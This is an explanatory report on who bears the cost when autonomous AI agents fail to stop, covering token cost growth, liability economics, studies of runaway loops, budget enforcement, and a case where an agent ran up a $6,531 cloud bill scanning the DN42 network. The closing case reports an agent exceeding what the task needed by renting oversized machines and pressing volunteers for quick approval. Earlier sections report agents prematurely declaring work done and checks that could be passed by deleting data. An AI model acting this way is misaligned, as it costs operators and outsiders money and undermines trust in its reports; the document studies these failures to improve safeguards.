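# Who Bears the Cost When Autonomous Agents Fail to Stop

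## Agents, metered bills and the incentive to build a stop

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until a task ends. People and firms use agents to repair software, gather information, fill in forms and operate other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Nearly every step costs money. The company that runs the model normally uses metered billing, which means it charges for the amount of text going in and coming out, with no fixed total. The agent may also rent computers, buy data or send traffic to strangers' machines. An agent that should have stopped, because it no longer makes useful progress or has gone past what its user authorised, keeps adding to these charges. Someone always pays for them, whether that is the person who started the agent, a company that sold the agent or the model behind it, or someone who never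 agreed to deal with an agent.

Whoever pays the bill when an agent fails to stop has a reason to prevent the next one, so who pays matters for more than fairness. Economists and lawyers have studied this connection since around 1970, mostly for car crashes, pollution and dangerous products. Their tools apply to agents with some adjustment, but using them requires a fairly exact picture of how an agent runs and how its costs build up.

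### The loop and the ways out of it

A run begins when someone sets a task. The program around the model sends it the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a file editor or a web search. The model replies with text, which may contain a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the record of the run, and sends the whole record back to the model for its next reply. Each pass is one step (many papers use "turn"). *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a core feature of the main toolkits for building agents.

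A run normally ends when the model replies with a finished answer and requests no further tool. That depends entirely on the model's judgment, which can be wrong. The agent may retry a command that cannot succeed, or keep polishing work that was good enough an hour earlier. A stop control is any mechanism that ends a run without relying on that judgment. A person can press a button to stop the run, or the program can end it at a step limit or a timeout. The program can also enforce a run budget, a ceiling on what one run may spend, by checking the running total before each paid call.

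Of these, only the run budget limits spending directly. A limit of 400 steps doesn't cap the bill, since one step may cost three cents and another two dollars. A timeout limits the bill even less if the agent can start several machines at once, and the button works only if somebody is watching. But to enforce a run budget, the program has to know the price of each call. That is easy for model use and harder for a rented server that keeps adding charges after the agent has moved on to something else.

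Most toolkits already supply at least one automatic limit. LangChain has a setting that caps the number of iterations, and disabling it may cause an infinite loop, according to its documentation. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops with an error once a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangGraph and CrewAI have comparable settings. Hou and colleagues, who confirmed unbounded loops in 47 agent projects, explain that developers may omit the limit, give it a value that has no effect, or place it outside the loop.

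One of their cases is code in the open-source project Bisheng that passes requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The code loops as long as the model's reply carries a flag marking a tool request. When the request is for a web search, the code adds the model's message and a tool message to the history, then calls the model again with the longer history. A break command ends only an inner loop over the individual requests, so the outer loop continues. The run stops if the model stops requesting searches, but the code has no step or time limit to stop it otherwise.

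### Why the late steps cost the most

That growing history is what makes a long run expensive. Model providers measure text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and charge for each token the model reads as well as each one it writes. Because every call carries the whole record, the model reads the first tool output again at every later step. Suppose the opening material is c tokens long and each step adds d tokens. Step k then reads c + (k − 1)d tokens, and a run of n steps reads in total

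n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The first term grows in line with n. The second grows roughly with the square of n, and in a long run it swamps the first. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) has the same expression in other letters, and derives from it how much the input grows when a run gets 1% longer. In a long run the answer is nearly 2%.

The figures below assume an opening of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 more per step, and an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens. They exclude the model's output.

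| Steps | Tokens read | Cost at full price | Full price of the last step | Cost with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $8.85 | $0.32 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $32.70 | $0.62 | $3.83 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125.40 | $1.22 | $13.64 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $490.80 | $2.42 | $51.26 |

At full price, a run with four times as many steps costs fifteen times as much. If someone notices a stuck agent at step 400 instead of step 200, the bill is nearly four times as large.

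Few real bills look like the full-price column. Providers commonly keep the results of processing recent text in a prefix cache and charge less when that text is repeated. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, re-priced 600 published runs of coding agents, assuming that cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate. In the simulation, 98.6% of the input came from the cache, and ignoring the discount overstated the cost by a factor of 7.1 on average. That figure depends on nearly perfect caching, and at 75% efficiency it drops to 2.4. Real caches miss because providers discard old entries and lose the benefit when a request moves to another machine. The last column of the table applies the same one-tenth ratio to the example, with each token billed at full price once and at a tenth of that price on every later step.

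Caching lowers the bill a great deal but flattens the cost curve only a little. In the example, 400 steps still cost more than thirteen times as much as 100. The cost of Kumar's runs grew more slowly, rising with the number of steps to the power 1.23, so runs with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much. The longer runs in the sample also had shorter tool outputs, which probably accounts for part of the difference. More importantly for the study of runaway runs, the publishers of the data had removed runs that hit a step limit or that the surrounding program cut short, so the 1.23 figure describes only agents that finished.

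A program can also keep the history short. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending the whole history with capping the size of each call. With 500 tokens per turn and a cap of 4,000, resending everything takes about 6 times as many input tokens at 100 turns and 13 times as many at 200. An agent can also hand parts of the job to other agents that start with short histories. In one comparison in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), this cut total use from about 1,029,000 tokens to 196,000 on tasks that both designs solved, though it used more on other kinds of task. Shorter histories make each step cheaper but don't end the run, so an agent with a fixed history can keep spending at a steady rate indefinitely.

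### The parties and the cheapest avoider

An agent's run can involve several parties. The model provider runs the AI model and sells access to it. The agent vendor, sometimes the same company, sells the product that uses the model. The operator sets the agent to work and gets the bill. A cloud host rents out the machines that run the agent or anything it starts. A run can also harm outsiders, such as the owner of a website that the agent floods with requests. Economists call the resulting loss an external cost because it falls outside the contract between buyer and seller.

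Each party sees a different part of the run. The provider can see how many tokens an account is using but has little idea what they are for. The vendor wrote the loop, so it can add one limit that covers every customer, but it cannot tell whether a given $500 run is worth the money. The operator can tell, but may not be watching. The host can see machines running and switch them off. An outsider can block the traffic after tracing its source.

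Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a longer list that includes suppliers of data and tools. They argue that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats delegation to an AI system as a version of the principal–agent problem, economists' term for the difficulties that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people cannot interpret. Since the agent is also the only participant that cannot be billed, the incentive to stop a runaway run has to fall on a company or a person.

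The best-known answer to the question of who should bear the cost of an accident comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) reasoned that efficiency favours putting the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, a party that lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily bargain with the least-cost avoider to get it to act. A single operator can hardly renegotiate terms with a large model provider, but a vendor that buys model access for thousands of customers perhaps can. This fallback may therefore put the cost of an agent's failure to stop on the vendor, even where the provider is better able to stop the agent.

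The rule tacitly assumes, as the economist Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, that either party could prevent the accident alone with one definite precaution, so only the one who can do so more cheaply should act. Runaway runs fit this assumption in part, since a hard cut-off at either the vendor's or the operator's end would stop them. Often, though, the precautions work together, with the vendor building the budget feature and the operator setting the limit. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa add in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that parties who cannot observe each other's costs of care may be unable to tell which of them is the cheaper avoider. They then cannot foresee how a court will decide, and the rule can fail to achieve its goal.

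### What a stop control is worth, and to whom

The test for whether a precaution is worth taking is short. In Shavell's simplest version, a precaution costs x. Without it, a loss of size h happens with probability p; with it, the probability drops to p′. The precaution pays for itself if

x < (p − p′)h

or in words, if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. A party that would bear the whole loss makes exactly this comparison on its own account. A party that would bear only a share s of the loss compares x with s(p − p′)h. If s is one tenth, that party will reject any precaution that costs more than a tenth of the loss it prevents.

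An invented example shows how much the two comparisons can differ. A vendor runs its own model and sells an agent to 10,000 customers. Each customer has a 2% chance per year of a runaway run that costs $5,000, so the vendor can expect 200 such runs a year and $1 million in charges. A control that costs $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, or 50 expected runs, and lower bills by $750,000. Half the price of a run covers computing and the other half is the vendor's margin, so spending on wasted computing would fall by $375,000.

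Suppose the vendor refunds 10% of runaway charges. The share rule already makes the control look unattractive, since a tenth of $750,000 is only $75,000 and the control costs $200,000. But the vendor's incentive is even weaker than this suggests, because it profits from runaway runs. On each one it keeps $4,500 after the refund and spends $2,500 on computing, which leaves a profit of $2,000. The control would prevent 150 of these runs, so the vendor would lose $300,000 in profit in addition to the $200,000 it spent on the control. The vendor would have to refund about 77% of the charges for the control to break even.

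A bill is a poor measure of harm because it includes the vendor's margin. In the same example, half of the $750,000 in avoided charges would have been margin, which is a transfer from customers to the vendor rather than a loss to society. Society loses the other $375,000, spent on computing that did nothing useful, plus whatever disruption the runs caused, such as the hours someone spent tracking down the problem and arguing about the invoice. On these figures the control is worth building, with a net gain of $175,000 before counting the disruption. If it had cost $500,000, it would still have saved customers more than its price, but it would have used up more resources than it saved unless the disruption was large.

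The transfer still matters to the person who pays it, and for a freelancer facing a $5,000 charge, it may be all that matters. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) deliberately sets distribution aside and counts only the benefits of an activity, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing them.

### Why customers might not get a control they would pay for

The vendor in the example profits by leaving the control out, but its customers would gain more from the control than the vendor would lose. After refunds, the control saves the average customer $67.50 a year in expected charges, and the vendor needs $50 per customer to cover the control and the lost margin. Both gain at any fee between the two, such as $60, and a rival that offered the control could take customers from a vendor that did not. A seller's profit from runaway runs therefore explains only part of any underinvestment,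 and something must also be keeping customers from buying the protection.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for many widely sold products, liability adds too little safety and compensation to justify its cost. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay the extra $25, and the manufacturer will fit the guard even without the threat of lawsuits. Buyers do avoid products they hear are dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s of cars accelerating suddenly. Liability is also expensive, with legal expenses averaging more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell note that the same reasoning applies to services,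 though the conclusions might differ.

Runaway bills suit this argument in one respect, because the charge arrives with a date and an amount, whereas a drug's side effects can take years to appear and are hard to trace. An angry customer can also post the invoice publicly. But Polinsky and Shavell also say the market response weakens when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or difficult to attribute to the product. A loss with a 2% yearly chance is rare for any one customer. And a customer can't tell from an invoice for 160 million tokens whether the fault lay with the agent, the model or a badly worded task. Their examples are also mostly of injury and death, which are more likely to make headlines than a stranger's computing bill.

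The bargain fails most simply when customers misjudge the risk. Someone who puts the chance of a runaway run at 1% instead of 2%, and still expects the control to remove three quarters of it, will value the control at $33.75 and refuse to pay $50. Customers can also easily misjudge the size of the loss, because costs grow faster than the number of steps. A person who has seen 100 steps cost $32.70 might guess about $131 for 400 steps, which would be $360 too low.

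Even customers who know the general risk may be unable to reward sellers who reduce it. Shavell's 1980 article illustrates this with restaurants. Suppose diners know how often restaurants cause food poisoning on average, but cannot tell a careful kitchen from a careless one. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, because diners would see only the higher price and go elsewhere. No restaurant gains by taking care, so the risk stays high even though everyone knows about it. Many buyers of agents are in the same position. They can read that a product limits its loops, but they need access to the code and some skill in reading it to check whether the limit covers the part that repeats.

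A guarantee could avoid this problem. Shavell remarks that customers who realise they do not know the risk might insist on one, which in effect makes the seller bear the losses and gives it a motive to reduce them. A vendor that promised to refund every runaway charge would not need to prove anything about its code. But the promise has to be credible, and customers have little reason to pay extra for it if the vendor can decide afterwards whether a run was a runaway or an expensive success, or can later rewrite its terms. Customers who underestimate the risk will not want to pay extra even for a credible promise.

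Full refunds for wasted spending would also give operators little reason to set a budget or check on their agents. In Shavell's model of accidents that both sides can help prevent, victims take no care if they are fully compensated whatever they do. The standard remedy is to make compensation depend on the victim taking reasonable care. For agents, that could mean refunding whatever a run spends beyond its budget, but only to operators who had set one.

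Outsiders have no part in these bargains. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger where a firm injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes, because these victims are not customers and cannot punish the firm by buying elsewhere. An agent's customer may even benefit from the harm, if the agent finishes its task sooner by bombarding someone else's website with requests. Giving buyers better information does not help the website's owner.

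An operator who cannot pay the full bill has less reason to want a control. Economists call people "judgment-proof" when they lack the means to pay for all the harm they might cause, and Shavell shows that they tend to take too little care because they can lose only what they own. An operator with $1,000 who faces a possible $5,000 charge will weigh a precaution as if the loss were $1,000. With the example's probabilities and no refund, a control that would save a solvent operator $75 a year in expected charges would save only $15 for this one, who would therefore turn it down even at its cost of $20 per customer. Whoever extended the credit bears the unpaid $4,000. A vendor that refunds nothing makes $2,500 on a solvent customer's runaway run, but here it collects $1,000 against $2,500 of computing and loses $1,500.

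## How often agents fail to stop, and what prevention costs

The vendor example used an invented 2% yearly chance of a runaway run. A real figure would require records of both ordinary and runaway runs, which model providers and agent vendors hold. Without those records, outside researchers have searched published code for loops without a limit, collected users' complaints, or paid for test runs and counted the tokens. Their work shows how the failures happen, how large the known bills are and what it costs to prevent them, but it doesn't give a yearly chance of a runaway bill.

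### Loops in published code

Hou and colleagues found the web-search loop in Bisheng in a scan of 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their program reads source code without running it, traces the paths by which an agent's output can lead to another paid call, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A limit on part of the path may not cap the total. For example, if an agent may take ten turns each time a reviewing step sends work back, and that step can send work back forever, the total number of turns is unlimited. The scan produced 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers checked each of those by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned.

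Seventeen of the loops retry a failed step without counting the retries. In a project called LiteRAG, the code prompts a model for a plan, ignores the error if the plan is garbled, and prompts again until it gets a readable one. Another 16 loops, including one in Bisheng, continue as long as the model requests tools or fails to give a usable answer. One of these is in a sample assistant from the chip maker NVIDIA, which responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the history and calling the model again. Fourteen more are conversations between agents with no limit on turns. Loops like these usually end because the model produces something acceptable after a try or two, so a developer can test the code for weeks without seeing the fault. An outsider can also deliberately trigger one by giving the agent a document or request that keeps causing errors.

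The 0.7% figure probably underestimates how many projects contain such loops. The scan covered only Python code built with eight toolkits. The language model that filtered the candidates sometimes discarded real loops. When the researchers repeated the filtering twice, it kept 64 and 60 of the 68. They also found seven loops that the scan had missed by comparing its results with alerts from two general-purpose AI tools. And they deliberately excluded agents that make no progress for reasons invisible in the code, such as one that keeps polishing a finished report. The count is also a poor guide to financial losses, because Hou and colleagues did not examine invoices. Some of the 68 loops may never have cost anyone money, and an agent with a generous step limit can pass the scan and still run up a large bill.

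### Overruns that users reported

Users do report their bills in complaints on the public pages of software projects. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. Another 47 entries record related problems, mostly cases where maintainers admitted that a spending control was missing or broken, or where a user asked for one. Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight types.

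| Type | Entries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | The agent repeats a failing step |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | The user cannot see the spending, or sees a wrong figure |
| Growing context | 13 | Each call carries more text than the last |
| Growing storage | 13 | Accumulating stored data inflates the cost |
| No budget feature | 12 | The toolkit has no working ceiling on total spending |
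| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents spend from one budget |
| Dropped settings | 6 | The software silently ignores an option the user set |
| Images and other media | 6 | One file takes up far more of the context than expected |

These counts are rough. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the original sorting (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many entries fit two types, such as a retry loop that continued because the software ignored the user's retry limit. Agreement was much higher (0.84) on the simpler question of whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request.

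The largest documented loss was about $2,150, reported by a single user of the open-source assistant Danswer, and it accounts for most of the losses in the catalogue. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days while the program was stuck repeatedly compacting its own history. The operators were billed for these overruns, though the maintainers who wrote the loops could most easily have prevented them. Maintainers often responded quickly to reports. Anthropic fixed the $235 fault in two days, and other projects fixed theirs on the day of the report. Khan found no overrun that a project had prevented before any user paid for it, but the catalogue is a collection of complaints, which would be unlikely to include one.

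The same selection method makes it impossible to calculate how often agents fail to stop. Khan chose projects that offered some cost control or had a complaint about runaway spending, then searched them for words such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". Nobody knows how many runs went well in the same period. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found at least one apparent case in 12 of them. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how likely a failure is per run or per customer, and only one person judged those cases. The collection also omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent. The number of entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, which could simply mean that more people were using agents.

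Two widely circulated incidents involve losses more than twenty times as large as any in Khan's catalogue. In one, an accounting agent supposedly made 15,000 calls and cost its owner about $50,000. People who retell the story credit it to Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. That is $3.33 per call. At the illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, a model would have to read 1.1 million tokens on every call to cost that much, so the agent must have used a much more expensive model or another paid service, or the figures are imprecise. In the other, two agents kept replying to each other until the bill reached $47,000. That story rests on one engineer's account, though Khan's largest loss also rests on one user's word. Bills of this size are quite possible, since a company has more to spend than a hobbyist and less reason to complain in public. But neither anecdote can support an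 estimate of what a typical runaway run costs.

### How much an ordinary run varies

To cap spending on a run, an operator needs to know roughly what a normal run costs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave 500 software repair tasks to agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent attempted each task four times. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

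Spending more barely improved the success rate. The second-cheapest attempt succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the rate levelled off after that. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that the agent was repeating work without making progress. Many expensive runs still succeeded, however, and a tight budget would have stopped those along with the failures.

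Bai and colleagues asked agents to forecast their own token use after inspecting the code. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Experts' estimates of how long a task would take were not much better at predicting token use. Of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task they rated at over an hour.

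A run budget is much easier to set for a job that an operator repeats every day than for a new one. An operator with a record of past costs could set a ceiling of three times the usual cost, which would let most repeat runs finish and catch a 30-fold overrun early. For a new job, an operator who relied on the agent's own estimate would tend to set the budget too low.

Agents also kept using tokens on tasks they could not do. All the models failed the same 100 of the 500 tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the 230 that all of them solved. The excess was under 500,000 tokens for the two GPT-5 models and about two million for Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot. Two million tokens cost $6 at the illustrative price, and well under a dollar if nearly all come from the cache, so these are not runaway bills. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise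 a hopeless task.

### Stopping too late and too early

Some newer models still manage a budget badly. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, jobs that involved sorting or labelling millions of items. Each run had ten hours and five million tokens, with cached text weighted less and output weighted more. That was far too few tokens to send every item to the model, so an agent had to build something that used fewer, such as a small program, and apply it to the whole set. The software running the agents ended 21 of the 60 runs when they reached the token budget. In eight of those 21, the agent had not delivered the required file of answers.

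The agents knew the rules and could check the remaining budget at any time. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and soon ran out. The 21 cut-offs don't measure how often agents fail to stop in normal use, because the researchers made the budget scarce on purpose. The eight runs that delivered nothing are more informative, because a customer would have paid for them without getting a product.

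Sonthalia and colleagues repeated all 21 runs without enforcing the cut-off to see how it had affected scores. Some of the new runs did far better. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the weak results stayed weak. Of the 60 runs, 48 had clearly done worse than the same model answering items one at a time, and 47 still did with the new runs included. The new runs were fresh attempts rather than continuations, and each model had only two runs per task, so luck explains part of the change in scores.

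Agents can also stop too soon. In one of the 60 runs, the agent opened the input file, saw the first 49 lines, ignored a warning that there was more, and declared the job complete with almost its whole budget unspent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the same fault in two long research projects, which both ended with less than half of their budget for model calls spent. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. Training or instructing agents to finish sooner would make this problem worse, which is a reason to set an external limit instead of trying to change the agent's judgment about when to stop.

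A cheaper idea is to enforce the ceiling and also tell the agent about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that an agent told of an enforced budget will waste less of it and solve at least as many tasks. The experiment compares this approach with silent enforcement and with a placebo, a neutral sentence of equal length, because any added instruction might change the agent's behaviour. The runs of GPT 5.6 Sol suggest that knowing the budget does not guarantee that an agent will keep to it.

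For an operator, the main cost of a budget may be the useful runs it cuts off. A firm might have 1,000 runs a month, ten of which would run away and cost $500 each. A $25 budget for each run would save $475 on each of those ten, or $4,750 in total. If every useful run it stops wastes $25 in charges and $40 of somebody's time, the budget saves money overall only if it stops fewer than 74 useful runs, or roughly one in thirteen. The firm can reduce this loss by having the program pause and ask for more money instead of discarding the work.

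### Checking before each call

To enforce a run budget strictly, a program must calculate the most each call could cost before making it. Suppose $0.40 of a $20 budget remains. The next call will read 100,000 tokens at $3 per million and may write up to 8,000 at $15 per million, so it could cost as much as $0.42 ($0.30 plus $0.12). That exceeds the remaining budget, so the program refuses the call. If enough money had remained, the program would have reserved $0.42, made the call and returned any unspent amount to the budget.

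Many existing tools check spending too late or count steps instead of dollars. Khan ran a stuck retry loop with a two-cent cap under five common arrangements. Three used the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call had returned. All five overspent in 30 of 30 trials, while Khan's own program, which checked before each call, never did. The tiny cap exaggerates the fault in the two dollar-based tools, because a late check lets through one extra call, which hardly matters when the budget is $20. Step limits did worse. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under one of them reached 1,395% of the cap.

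Enforcing a cost cap takes little engineering when one agent makes one call at a time. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates kept to the cap as well as Khan's program, which has more than a thousand lines.

### Several agents, one budget

Sub-agents working in parallel can overspend a shared budget even if each of them checks it. Suppose three of them share a $1 budget and each is about to make a $0.40 call. If all three check the balance before any has recorded a charge, each finds $1 available, and together they spend $1.20. If m agents run at once and no call costs more than c, the overspend can be as much as (m − 1)c, which is $0.80 for these three agents and $398 for 200 agents making $2 calls.

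The standard fix is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Another is to give each agent its own share of the budget in advance. Khan tested both against an unprotected version with no lock. Each trial used three sub-agents, and the amounts below are in thousandths of a cent.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to call | Spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
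| Shared, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, locked (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared, locked (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided, larger cap | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the summary, Khan counts three disciplined versions that never overspent, but the detailed results list these four. Only the locked Python version provides a clean comparison. One of the divided versions kept to its cap by refusing every call, and the other had a cap of 100, which even the careless version would not have exceeded. The locked version in Rust, a programming language that can catch some errors before a program runs, used a much shorter prompt that cost almost nothing. Khan also set the model to answer in nearly the same way each time, so the 30 trials provide little more evidence than one. But the arithmetic of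 the overspend does not depend on the number of trials, and 11 entries in the catalogue involve sub-agents spending from one budget.

In Khan's design, Rust prevents a developer from leaving out the lock by accident, because a program that lets two agents hold the same budget will not compile. Most agent toolkits are written in Python, which offers no such guarantee.

### Reserving too much

The locked version can refuse calls that the budget would have covered. Each call actually cost 23 units, so two would have fitted under the cap of 60. But the program reserved 31 units for each, and two reservations come to 62, so it allowed only one. In a trial with a working agent toolkit and a cap of five cents, Khan's program served 22 tasks, refused 18, and finished with about a cent unspent, enough for five more tasks at the average cost.

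Over 5,190 calls, Khan's simplest estimator reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Caching widens such gaps. If nearly all of the 100,000 tokens in the earlier example came from the cache and the model wrote only 1,000, the call would cost about five cents against a reservation of 42 cents. An estimator that learns from previous calls lowered the median to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly with the provider's tool reduced the excess to 10% or less, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or six to twelve minutes over 400 steps.

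A reservation ties up real money if the operator pays in advance, but is only bookkeeping if the operator is invoiced monthly. On Khan's figures, an operator who pays in advance and runs 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would need to commit $3,000 a day to spend $500.

Hidden reasoning makes the estimate much harder. Some models reason at length before they answer, and the provider bills for this text although the customer never sees it. Khan puts the hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and says that the ordinary output limit does not cap it. Reservations for such work were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's own limit on reasoning per call, and using the run budget to track the total across calls. At $15 per million tokens, a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

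A budget also depends on honest and complete usage reports. When an operator cancels a reply halfway, for example, the final count may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true charges, and two thirds of the runs went over their caps, by 14% on average. When the provider reported only a fifth, every run went over, by 138% on average. Checking the ledger against the real bill after every three calls cut the average overspend from 138% to 23%, but this check requires the provider to make up-to-date billing figures available during the run.

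### Counting attempts in advance

Many jobs pass through several steps, and a failure in a late step can send the work back to an earlier one. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give a formula for the most attempts that such a job can make:

attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here m₁ is the number of attempts allowed at the first step, m₂ at the second, and so on, and R is the number of times the whole job may send work back. A job with five steps, four attempts per step and two returns can make at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. Between returns, no step can exceed its own allowance, so one pass through the job takes at most 20 attempts. Each return resets the allowances of the steps it reopens, which in the worst case is all of them.

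R has to be a single counter for the whole job. If each step had its own limit on returns, two steps could keep reopening each other while both still appeared to be within their limits. Every number in the formula is in the settings file, so an operator can calculate the worst case before starting the run.

The result limits the number of attempts but not the cost of each one, which may be an agent session of 400 steps. To limit total spending, the operator also has to cap spending per attempt. With a $2 cap, the 60 attempts would cost at most $120. Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce a limit during each attempt, and they reserve part of it so that an agent stopped at the limit can still write a handover. Such a handover could have helped in the eight runs that returned nothing in Sonthalia and colleagues' test.

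Another of their rules ends a job after a set number of attempts without progress. In one test, the limits were ten attempts in total and three without progress. The worker made two useful attempts and then stalled, and the rule stopped it after the fifth. The worker was a simple script, so the test shows that the counter works but doesn't show that the software can recognise progress in a real agent's output.

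Bhardwaj and colleagues use a separate check that the agent cannot edit to decide when a step is finished, and they ignore the agent's own claim to be done. When they tested the checks in their own published catalogue, they found 47 faulty ones that had already passed review. One was meant to confirm that an account book balanced and that every transaction had a category. An empty book meets both conditions, so an agent could pass the check by deleting the accounts. Another was meant to catch invented legal citations but recognised only citations to law reports on its own list, so it missed made-up cases from any other series. After repairs, the checks caught all 209 deliberately damaged files in one test, but they missed a new kind of damage 23% of the time.

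Faults of this kind save money at first because they end a run too early. A check that wrongly rejects good work instead costs money, because it makes the agent use up its whole allowance. The researchers also had a loop in which a missing setting prevented the agent from starting, so every run used all its permitted attempts and stopped at the limit without doing any work.

### What products include

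Agent products limit spending less often than they limit steps, and some step limits apply by default. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined two recent products in August 2026. Microsoft's Agent Framework had an iteration limit, but they could find no documented limit on tokens or elapsed time. An open-source agent program from the Chinese company DeepSeek limited only the number of rounds, and its documentation listed token, price and time budgets as future work. The program also relied on the agent's own report that a job was complete.

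Operators can find spending limits elsewhere. LiteLLM, a program that sits between an agent and several model providers, offers budgets tied to access keys, though in Khan's test it checked them only after each call. Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off a session that passes a set amount. The open-source project Paperclip has a monthly budget, and users of another, nanobot, have proposed a cap per message. Model providers also offer account-level caps, which apply to all the agent runs on an account together. Someone has to choose an amount and turn on each of these limits, so they don't protect an operator who has never thought about runaway runs.

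Vendors have a legitimate reason besides revenue to leave such limits off, since a default has to suit customers whose normal runs cost ten cents as well as those whose normal runs cost $50. Khan's catalogue includes a complaint that an example in the official documentation for Pydantic AI, another agent toolkit, failed because it exceeded the default token limit.

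## The network scan that cost an operator $6,531 in a day

In May 2026, an operator who apparently had none of these limits gave an agent access to a cloud account and told it to map DN42, a hobbyist network. Its members practise running internet infrastructure by linking their machines over encrypted connections and using the same routing and naming systems as the public internet. Newcomers apply to join by submitting a proposed change, or pull request, to a registry that volunteers maintain. Network engineer Lan Tian published the agent's messages and logs of the members' chat in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

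### From a request for help to a bill

On 9 May, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request in the registry. The agent behind it wrote that its user wanted it to join DN42 and create an index of the network. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide, closed the request and told it to ask its owner for permission.

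The owner agreed, and the agent submitted a pull request with a plan to scan every address in a huge private range once an hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) points out that no amount of bandwidth would have made this possible. The range holds about 10³⁶ addresses. One member estimated that checking a single standard block at that speed would take on the order of a thousand years, and the range contains about 72 quadrillion such blocks.

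The agent rented the machines anyway. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the operator had given it full access to AWS. It chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each and added load balancers, which spread traffic between machines. It then ran its deployment template repeatedly and duplicated the whole set. DN42 members reckoned that a $5-a-month server could have handled the job. Instead of switching the machines off while it waited, the agent pressed the maintainers to approve its request quickly because the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

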